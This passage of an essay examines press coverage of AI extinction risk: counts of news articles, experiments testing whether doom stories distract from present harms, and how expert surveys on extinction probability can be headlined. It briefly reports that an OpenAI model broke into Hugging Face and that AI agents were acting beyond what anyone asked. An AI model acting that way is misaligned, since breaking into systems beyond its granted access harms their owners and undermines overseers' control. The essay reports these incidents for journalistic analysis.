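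Transformer comes close to this rule by promising to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them. Its policy on reporters' personal ties covers romantic and financial relationships but specifically excludes friendships, a large omission in a field where donors, researchers and reporters often know each other.

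## Does the press overplay extinction, and does that draw attention from present harms?

Researchers who have counted articles find that extinction gets fairly little coverage, though people who distrust the advocates' funders often suspect that it gets more than it deserves. In the largest count, about 7% of the news articles that described any harm from AI mentioned an existential risk. Even that much coverage might still distract people from present harms, but experiments have tested this only on individual readers.

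### How often extinction comes up

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identify and summarize any negative effects of AI in each article, and it found some in 16,312. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and the model sorted the rest.

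Half of the 16,312 articles mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs or election misinformation, and a third mentioned legal harms or rights violations. Existential risk, which here included losing control of AI as well as extinction, appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection.

These figures are rough, because about 15% of GPT-4o's labels were plainly wrong when the researchers checked them against their own. Errors at that rate could shift the 7% somewhat, but they couldn't have made it this low if the press had written mainly about extinction.

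Environmental harm, such as AI's use of water and electricity, appeared in only 1.86% of the articles. Existential risk appeared in nearly four times as many, which critics worried about data centers could fairly call lopsided. But discrimination and bias appeared in 13%, nearly twice the share for existential risk.

Measuring how much coverage extinction gets can't by itself show that the press overplays it, because the right amount depends on how likely extinction is. A 7% share of coverage would be far too much if the risk were one in a billion, but somewhat too little if it were one in ten.

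Right-wing outlets brought up existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, takes a closer look at six countries, including the United States, Britain and India, using 12,385 articles from the same period. It uses different categories, one of which combines extinction with ordinary malfunctions. About a fifth of the American articles fell into that category, but that figure doesn't show how many were about extinction. Within the category, right-wing American outlets tended to write about AI wiping out humanity, while left-wing ones wrote about unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT with easily broken guardrails. The researchers support this with examples instead of counts, and only about 6% of the American articles came from right-wing outlets, so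 the contrast is suggestive at best.

Before ChatGPT, the leading American papers mentioned extinction even less often. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students read 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, and coded each on 40 points. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and only "a few" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Just five mentioned mass unemployment. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it tended to be complaining about hype. This study is more careful than the 27-country one because people read every article, but it covers a quiet year for AI news.

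The launch of ChatGPT made news coverage of AI more anxious, but not much more focused on superhuman machines. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, the study that recorded the surge in AI news, covers 5,846 articles published by 18 popular free news sites in the six months on either side of the launch. The researchers used software that labels what is happening in a sentence, such as one person warning another. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other kinds of statement. But the share that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9%.

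Two of the researchers also read 400 of the sentences about danger. Many of the new worries were specific, such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague threats also rose, from about 15% of the sentences to about 29%. A reader who hears only that AI is "dangerous" may well think of *The Terminator* when the writer meant phishing emails.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied what kind of story the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil told about AI from June 2020 to September 2023, rather than how often they mentioned each risk. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than people assume. The newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks that treating AI as inevitable served the big technology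 companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist it. Yudkowsky could make the same complaint, though Magalhães probably didn't have him in mind.

### Why it seems like more

Someone who remembers the press being full of doom isn't necessarily wrong, because AI coverage as a whole grew rapidly. In the ChatGPT study, 15 articles mentioned artificial general intelligence before the launch and 100 did afterward, although their share of the coverage hardly changed. A person who reads the news in general would have come across the idea nearly seven times as often, even though someone who reads only AI news would have noticed no difference.

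Headlines are also gloomier than the articles under them. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies technology coverage, cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023. Only 13% were about positive uses of AI. Many people read only the headline, whereas a researcher who codes the full text may find one sentence about extinction among ten paragraphs about regulation.

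Counts also give every article the same weight, however many people read it. Weiss-Blatt reports that a Guardian writer said his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on its best-case scenarios. If 7% of articles were about extinction and each had five times the readership of any other, they would account for about 27% of all reading, and an editor who watched the traffic would have a reason to commission more of them.

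Averages over long periods also hide short peaks in coverage. The ChatGPT study ended on 31 May 2023, a day after the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, so it missed nearly all coverage of the statement. The 27-country study includes that summer, when the cover of TIME read "THE END OF HUMANITY", but averages it with the rest of a 34-month period. None of the counts goes beyond October 2024, so they can't show whether the press overplayed extinction in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The share that month was surely far above 7%.

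The samples also leave out important newspapers. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the 27-country study, largely because of paywalls, and the ChatGPT study excluded subscription sites such as the New York Times. These gaps matter because a few reporters write much of the coverage. In an earlier sample of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets, Cade Metz wrote more than 200.

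Some researchers complain instead that AI coverage is too positive. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, describes a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to companies' products or announcements. A later review of 30 studies found that most of them described largely positive coverage. Much of this research predates ChatGPT, but for most of the past decade, an article about AI was more likely to be about a new product than about extinction.

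### A mention is not an endorsement

None of these studies measures how sympathetic journalists are to the people who warn of extinction, and no published content analysis seems to measure that directly. A researcher counting articles on existential risk would include both a respectful profile of Yudkowsky and Philip Ball's article about extinction, which called apocalyptic AI "fantasies" in its headline.

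Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each article stressed the benefits or the drawbacks of AI, not how fairly it treated the case that AI could cause extinction. A writer who dismisses superintelligence as marketing and one who fears it could both stress the drawbacks. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) come closer in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They analyzed millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024, interviewed AI professionals, and identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates. But they map the positions people argue over and don't score each article for fairness either.

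Two coders could fairly easily record whether each article gives any reason why an AI might harm people, whether anyone in it defends that reason, and whether anyone disputes it. If they found that 7% of articles mention extinction but only 1% explain why it might happen, that would considerably change the argument about whether the press overplays extinction.

### The distraction argument

Many critics worry less about how many articles cover extinction than about the topics those articles displace. Researchers made this complaint well before ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it makes vivid stories, but that it isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

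The best-known statement of the argument is a June 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". A week later, The Washington Post quoted critics who said people warning of existential risk obsess over one kind of catastrophe and exclude many others.

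By September 2026 the argument had become more political. Lennard, who complained in The Intercept that data centers and war machines were being neglected, added that technology executives were getting incredibly rich in the meantime. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) went further and argued that the industry's talk of extinction misdirects both opposition to AI and regulation of it. Nature's editors had described the distraction as a mistake about priorities, whereas Truthdig describes it as a tactic. Supporting that claim requires evidence of what executives intended as well as of what happened.

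Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who compared humans to gorillas, replied to Nature in *Big bang, low bar*. He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's centre on existential risk, so he had a stake in the answer. A newspaper reader can worry about both biased software and extinction, but an editor with one AI reporter has to choose which story to assign.

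*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques the distraction argument more systematically. One supposed step in that argument is that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money drew attention from current harms. But the paper grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract people, as could abstract talk about future systems that explicitly plays down present harms.

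Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and others, and that waiting for a danger that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that these people don't matter until then. This is a strong objection to putting off work on present harms, but a weaker one to working on both, since extinction would also kill the people she is worried about.

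### Testing it on readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would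 be.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen. In the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points, as if one worry about AI had encouraged another. In the third they rose by 0.12, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. (They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck.)

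In the second experiment, however, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the same adjustment. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which was indistinguishable from zero. That is reassuring, but half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, so nobody has checked whether the drop would reappear in Britain.

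"Do not distract" is therefore a slightly stronger title than the results support. The paper itself concludes that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Any effect was probably small, though. A calculation from the published figures for the third experiment suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising given that existential harm could mean human extinction. Perhaps some people weren't picturing extinction literally, or had already rated present harms near the top of the scale.

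Both sides can overstate this study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones. Her participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same sitting, so we can't infer what weeks of alarming coverage would do. They could also say they were worried about every risk at once, while an editor has limited space and can't cover everything.

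### Newsrooms and legislators

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, also makes this distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect regulators' attention, funding and the choice of experts. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Summits and legislative committees have limited time, so sessions and hearings on extinction could leave fewer for present harms.

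The content analyses give some indirect evidence about newsrooms. In the ChatGPT study, the average number of AI articles rose from 132 a month to 842. Stories about extinction and stories about fraud both increased, since with that much growth one didn't have to replace the other. In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets wrote more about existential risk than left-wing ones and much less about environmental harm (0.7% of articles against 2.4%). Extinction stories could be displacing environmental ones, but a simpler explanation is that right-wing outlets tend to be less interested in environmental harm generally.

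The public's complaints about AI also suggest that if the extinction warnings were meant to distract people from present harms, they failed. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), until Coxon resigned, much of the backlash was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. By then, the heads of the leading companies had been warning about extinction for more than three years. The backlash might have been larger without the warnings, but there is no way to test that.

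Some people who want AI regulated doubt that warning of extinction is a good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning and policy groups, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction warnings would also do little to distract people from present harms. But they wrote this ten months before Coxon's posts reached a huge audience.

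A researcher could test whether extinction coverage distracts legislators by comparing bills and hearings on present harms before and after a surge in that coverage. September 2026 would be a good month to study, but bills take time to write, so it may be a year or more before anyone can tell whether work on deepfakes or data centers slowed down.

### The movement behind the warnings

Weiss-Blatt agrees that the press writes too much about doom. But while Lennard and Truthdig think extinction stories help the AI companies, she thinks they help a movement that wants to stop the companies, and that journalists hide this by quoting its members without saying who they are. She writes that she found little in-depth reporting on the rationalists and effective altruists, and that their biggest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, rarely appeared in stories about the danger.

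She has good evidence that the movement matters. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He was boasting, but his examples include people who posted on the site or attended the community's workshops. She also points out that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, is no longer a small nonprofit. It received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, and readers of a story about one of its proposals would want to know that.

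Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to find out who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. Those are sensible questions, but she is wrong to say that the advocates' scenarios are riddled with holes and that "the validity of the claims hardly matters", when their validity matters more than anything else in the story.

She also draws too sharp a line when she writes that the optimists build AI while the "doomsayers" try to stop them. Anthropic's leaders both build AI and warn about it, which is why one critic can describe the extinction warnings as a story the industry tells and another as an attack on the industry. Each theory fits some of the people involved, but neither fits Geoffrey Hinton very well.

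Her complaint about missing context probably applies better to short news stories than to magazines and books, which have described the movement at length. Nobody seems to have counted how many stories include that context. A researcher could start by searching the roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk in the 27-country study for "effective altruism", "rationalist" and the names of the main donors.

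## How can a reporter balance sympathy with scrutiny?

A reporter who covers AI risk has to describe a disagreement among experts without misleading readers about how many people hold each view or how good their reasons are. Many journalists who covered global warming handled a similar problem badly by giving both sides equal space.

### False balance

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. In just over half of the sampled articles, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were helping to warm the planet and the view that the warming was entirely natural, even though climate scientists increasingly agreed on the first. ScienceBlog quotes Maxwell Boykoff as saying that the newspapers "significantly downplayed scientific understanding" of the human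 role.

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal. If 95 of 100 scientists agree and a reporter quotes one from each side, readers will think the field is evenly split, even though every sentence in the article is true. The usual remedy is to report what most experts think and how many disagree.

That remedy works better for facts than for decisions. *boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confused scientific findings with judgments about what to do, because they also wanted newspapers to reflect scientists' agreement that governments must act at once. Climate scientists know how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, but voters can reasonably disagree with them about how much to pay to cut emissions.

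A reporter covering AI can distinguish facts from forecasts and political choices. OpenAI disclosed that its model broke into Hugging Face, so a reporter doesn't need to find someone to deny it. The claim that a future AI will kill everyone is a forecast. Whether governments should ban training more capable models is a political choice, and people who agree on the forecast can disagree about the ban.

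The weight of expert opinion on the forecast is hard to judge. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) examined 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a question about the chance of extinction or something comparably bad. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Suppose a television producer books Yudkowsky, who puts the chance above 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear is absurd. The debate would be balanced, but it would misrepresent the field because both guests are sure of their views and the typical researcher is not.

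It is also unclear who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, usually know less about AI. In a 2022 study, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts, so a reporter who relied on the AI experts would describe a risk about eight times as large.

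Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of thermometer readings, but we can check some of the AI researchers' other forecasts. In 2023 they expected AI to take about 22 years to become able to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and it was solving famous open problems within three years. So the experts can be badly wrong about AI, though we can't infer from this whether their estimates of the extinction risk are too low or too high.

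Finally, many of the experts work for AI companies. Readers may suspect a sales pitch if reporters quote them, but leaving them out excludes most of the people who have worked with unreleased models, since only a few outside testers have done so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey Kauk used offers some reassurance, since researchers in industry and in universities both gave median estimates of at least 5%.

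### Three true headlines from one survey

Katja Grace, who caught Chivers giving two incompatible reasons for writing his book, leads AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The group ran another survey in 2024, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

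Grace and her colleagues asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of people gave at least 10%. An editor could therefore choose any of these headlines:

- Typical AI researcher sees 5% chance of extinction-level disaster
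- AI researchers put chance of extinction-level disaster at 16% on average
- Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction-level disaster

An invented group of 15 researchers shows how all three can be true. Their answers, which closely reproduce the survey's results, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The median is the eighth answer, 5%. The mean is 16.2% (243 divided by 15). Seven of the 15, or 47%, said 10% or more.

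The first headline makes 5% sound like the field's measurement of the risk, but only two of these 15 people gave that answer. The second suggests that a typical researcher thinks the odds are about the same as in Russian roulette, but three very worried people supply 180 of the 243 points, and the mean for the other 12 is about 5%. Still, someone who had no idea which researcher to trust could reasonably average all their answers.

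The third headline depends on which threshold the editor chooses. "Most AI researchers put the chance below 10%" is equally true and sounds much calmer. The exact wording also matters, because people tend to pick round numbers like 10%. The paper's summary counts people who gave "at least" 10%, but a later sentence describes them as giving "greater than" 10%. Among the 15 imaginary researchers, that change would cut the share from 47% to 27%.

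The question covered both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, such as people living on under machines they can't control. AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It may not be much, since some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. A headline with "human extinction" in it would therefore be wrong, and "extinction-level" needs an explanation in the first few paragraphs.

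Grace and her colleagues also tried different wordings on different people, chosen at random. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the full set of results in the journal version of the paper, which came out in 2025:

| What the question asked about | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
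| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

In the second row, people gave extinction from losing control of AI a higher probability than extinction from AI by any means. Losing control is only one of those means, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Describing a specific scenario probably made the danger easier to imagine. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the difference shows that these numbers are not precise.

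Wording had a much larger effect in another study, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower after reading the odds of unlikely events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once and that experts are less likely to be so confused about percentages.

Only 15% of the people Grace and her colleagues contacted took the survey, which is a reason to treat the results with caution but not to ignore them. If everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. But the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so worried people had no obvious reason to reply more often, and the organizers offered everyone $50. People who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

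A news story could fairly say, "Half of the AI researchers who answered this question in 2023 put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or less, but nearly half put it at 10% or more." This is longer than a headline, but it shows readers that the researchers disagree. TIME's *Katja Grace* left out the disagreement in another of the survey's results. It said that the researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize safety research, when 70% of them wanted society to give it more priority than it gets now.

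Newer surveys don't replace this one, because their questions are different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their median estimate for the chance of this by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A reporter would be wrong to compare that 10% with the earlier 5% and write that experts' fear of extinction had doubled, because the newer question isn't about extinction and the 10% assumes rapid progress.

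For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds.

Forecasters can misdescribe their own results. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of their panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance of rapid progress. But the experts would have given the same answer if they all expected slow progress and thought 23% of their colleagues would misjudge it. The institute corrected its report after readers complained.

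Experts disagree about the risk, but a reporter in a hurry who asks three chatbots what experts think might get roughly the same number from each and conclude that they agree. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

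### Advice that points in different directions

Before ChatGPT, people who advised journalists on covering AI worried mainly about hype. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) drew on more than 50 articles from major publications. The most frequent pitfalls include suggestive pictures, exaggeration, terms taken from company publicity and failure to mention limitations, according to CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*. Reporters should still avoid these.

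The first pitfall on the list has aged less well. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon be able to. One of their examples is a sentence about AI taking over tasks like grading, which leaves out the people who decide to use the software. That was a good objection in September 2022. By the summer of 2026, though, AI agents were doing things nobody had asked for, and a reporter who followed the rule literally could not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face or explained what the advocates fear. A reporter can still serve the rule's purpose by naming the company that ran the agent, stating what task and access the company gave it, and then describing what the agent did.

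Émile Torres wants reporters to learn about the people behind the technology. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) lists seven questions that every journalist covering the race to superintelligence should be able to answer, ideally "off the top of their heads". The first is what TESCREAL means and how it relates to the race, and the second is what people in the movement mean by an existential risk.

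Torres belonged to the movement for ten years, and the second question is a very good one. Bostrom's original definition, from 2002, covers events that would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. If machines or altered humans replaced us and flourished, that might not count. If people survived forever but never got beyond today's technology, it might. Most readers would be astonished by both, so a reporter should ask any advocate who uses the phrase whether they mean that everyone dies. (The researchers in the 2023 survey were answering a question about humans, so Torres's point doesn't apply to their estimates.)

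Torres's answer to the first question needs more checking. Torres claims that every major company in the race "directly emerged" from the TESCREAL movement. This is a fair description of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta began as a social network. Brennan doubts that the label explains much. A reporter can learn the history from Torres without accepting the conclusion.

Torres names Kelsey Piper and Transformer founder Shakeel Hashim among the few journalists who already know about the movement. Piper and Hashim evidently don't think this knowledge settles whether AI is dangerous. The Argument, which Piper joined in 2025, wanted reviewers of Yudkowsky's book to ask above all whether it was right, and Transformer states its own view of AI risk openly. On this view, journalists should give readers a judgment of the argument and state their own position plainly.

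Chivers described his work similarly in a 2020 interview. He said he tries to find out what is true by weighing one line of evidence against another, and then to persuade readers that it isn't wrong or evil to hold a view they dislike. The second aim suits a columnist better than a news reporter, whose readers may not expect persuasion.

Garance Burke, who wrote the Associated Press's guidance on AI, prefers traditional questions. She told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask whether the systems work, who is making money from them and which communities they may hurt. These questions are excellent for covering a hiring program but less helpful for a superintelligence, because nobody can find out whether it works until someone builds it.

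These people would have given a reporter different instructions on the day Jacob Coxon resigned, and a short article can't follow all of them well. Kapoor and Narayanan's list would have made the reporter wary of repeating the claim that AI might soon act on its own. Torres would have wanted an explanation of the movement Coxon came from, Burke would have asked who stood to gain, and The Argument would have asked whether Coxon was right.

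The best order depends on the headline. If it repeats a warning that AI could kill everyone, the article should explain early why some people believe it and give the best objection. If the story is about who runs the AI companies and what they hope to build, Torres's history belongs near the top. Kapoor and Narayanan's list is most useful at the end, when an editor can use it to catch exaggerations.

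### Strange people with an argument

Jack Parsons, who helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also practiced occult magic. A profile that left out the magic would be badly incomplete, but readers couldn't tell from his magic whether his rocket fuel worked.

Rationalists' songs, group houses and fan fiction belong in an article about rationalists for the same reason. They become a problem when they replace the argument, as Zack Davis complained the phrase "near-religious" did. A reporter can check for this by deleting every odd detail from a draft and seeing whether the rest still explains why these people are afraid. If it doesn't, the reporter has probably used the details in place of a refutation.

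A reporter can also ask whether the same detail would appear in a profile of a skeptic. If the reporter would leave out a skeptical professor's lunch, Bostrom's vegetable smoothie needs a better justification than adding color. It may have one, since drinking his lunch to save time suggests something about how he values time. Such details matter most when the person profiled is asking for power or trust.

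### Motives and arguments

Bode says that the tech industry "convinced the press to hyperventilate" in September 2026, and that talk of doom serves several of the industry's purposes. If he is right about those purposes, what should readers think about the danger?

Say, to use invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's next model will be dangerous, and then hears the chief executive say it could be. If the model is dangerous, the executive would say so 80% of the time. If it isn't, the executive would still say so 60% of the time, because it makes the product sound powerful. Out of 100 such cases, the reader should expect the warning in 8 where the model is dangerous and 54 where it isn't, so the chance of danger given the warning is 8 in 62, or about 13%.

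A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from an engineer who would lose money by speaking up. If the engineer would give the warning in 40% of the dangerous cases but only 5% of the safe ones, the same calculation raises the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 47%.

So a selfish motive can make a warning almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it was before the executive spoke. Many critics of the industry write as though it did. The calculation applies only to testimony. If the executive gives an argument that anyone can check, the reporter should check it first and can mention the motive afterward.

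### Getting in without giving in

Chivers got access because rationalists vouched for him, and AI companies also offer access, such as interviews with executives and early use of new models. Reporters should usually accept it, because without it they have to rely on their subjects' enemies and former friends, who also have motives for what they say.

Sympathetic reporters risk taking their criticisms from the same people as their story. For example, in AI Impacts' unusually frank account of its survey, Grace lists weaknesses that a hostile reporter might have missed, including the uncertainty about what "extinction" covers. But she also says that they don't affect the main result about experts' concern. An outsider might ask a more basic question, such as whether people who know little about AI safety are worth surveying on it. That question casts doubt on the low estimates as well as the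 high ones.

A reporter can let sources correct facts and quotations before publication while refusing to let them see the conclusions. A reporter can also test the insiders' best argument by taking it to the most capable person who rejects it, then taking the reply back to the insiders. Chivers chose weak opponents, so his readers never saw how the rationalists would have handled a strong one. If the reporter agreed to conditions to get an interview, such as written questions only, readers should know about them.

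### The same tests for critics and companies

Torres thinks it is misleading to report that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone without adding that one aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would "almost certainly" lead to our extinction as well. Although Torres is a critic of the doomers, this is also a forecast of human extinction. It may be correct, but reporters should still ask Torres, as they would ask Yudkowsky, how likely that outcome is, how it would happen, and what evidence would make the forecast less convincing.

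The 2023 survey also contains good material for critics. About 55% of the researchers who answered one question said people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The headline "Most AI researchers say public fears rest on misunderstanding" would be close to accurate but misleading, because those researchers may have been thinking of *The Terminator*, and the typical respondent still put the chance of an extinction-level disaster at 5% or more. An editor who would reject the survey's scariest headline as misleading should reject this one too.

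Reporters scrutinize companies too little when the news is good. In the British study that Nieman Lab describes, a third of the sources in articles about AI came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. When an executive promises that AI will cure most diseases, reporters often ask for a release date rather than the proof they would ask of someone who says it will kill us. Both people are making predictions about a machine nobody has built.

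In On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker discussed how people who exaggerate AI's power and people who play it down both risk misunderstanding the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist mostly protects reporters against exaggerating. To avoid playing AI down, reporters could ask every skeptic to name something AI won't be able to do by a particular date, write down the answer, and call back when the date arrives.
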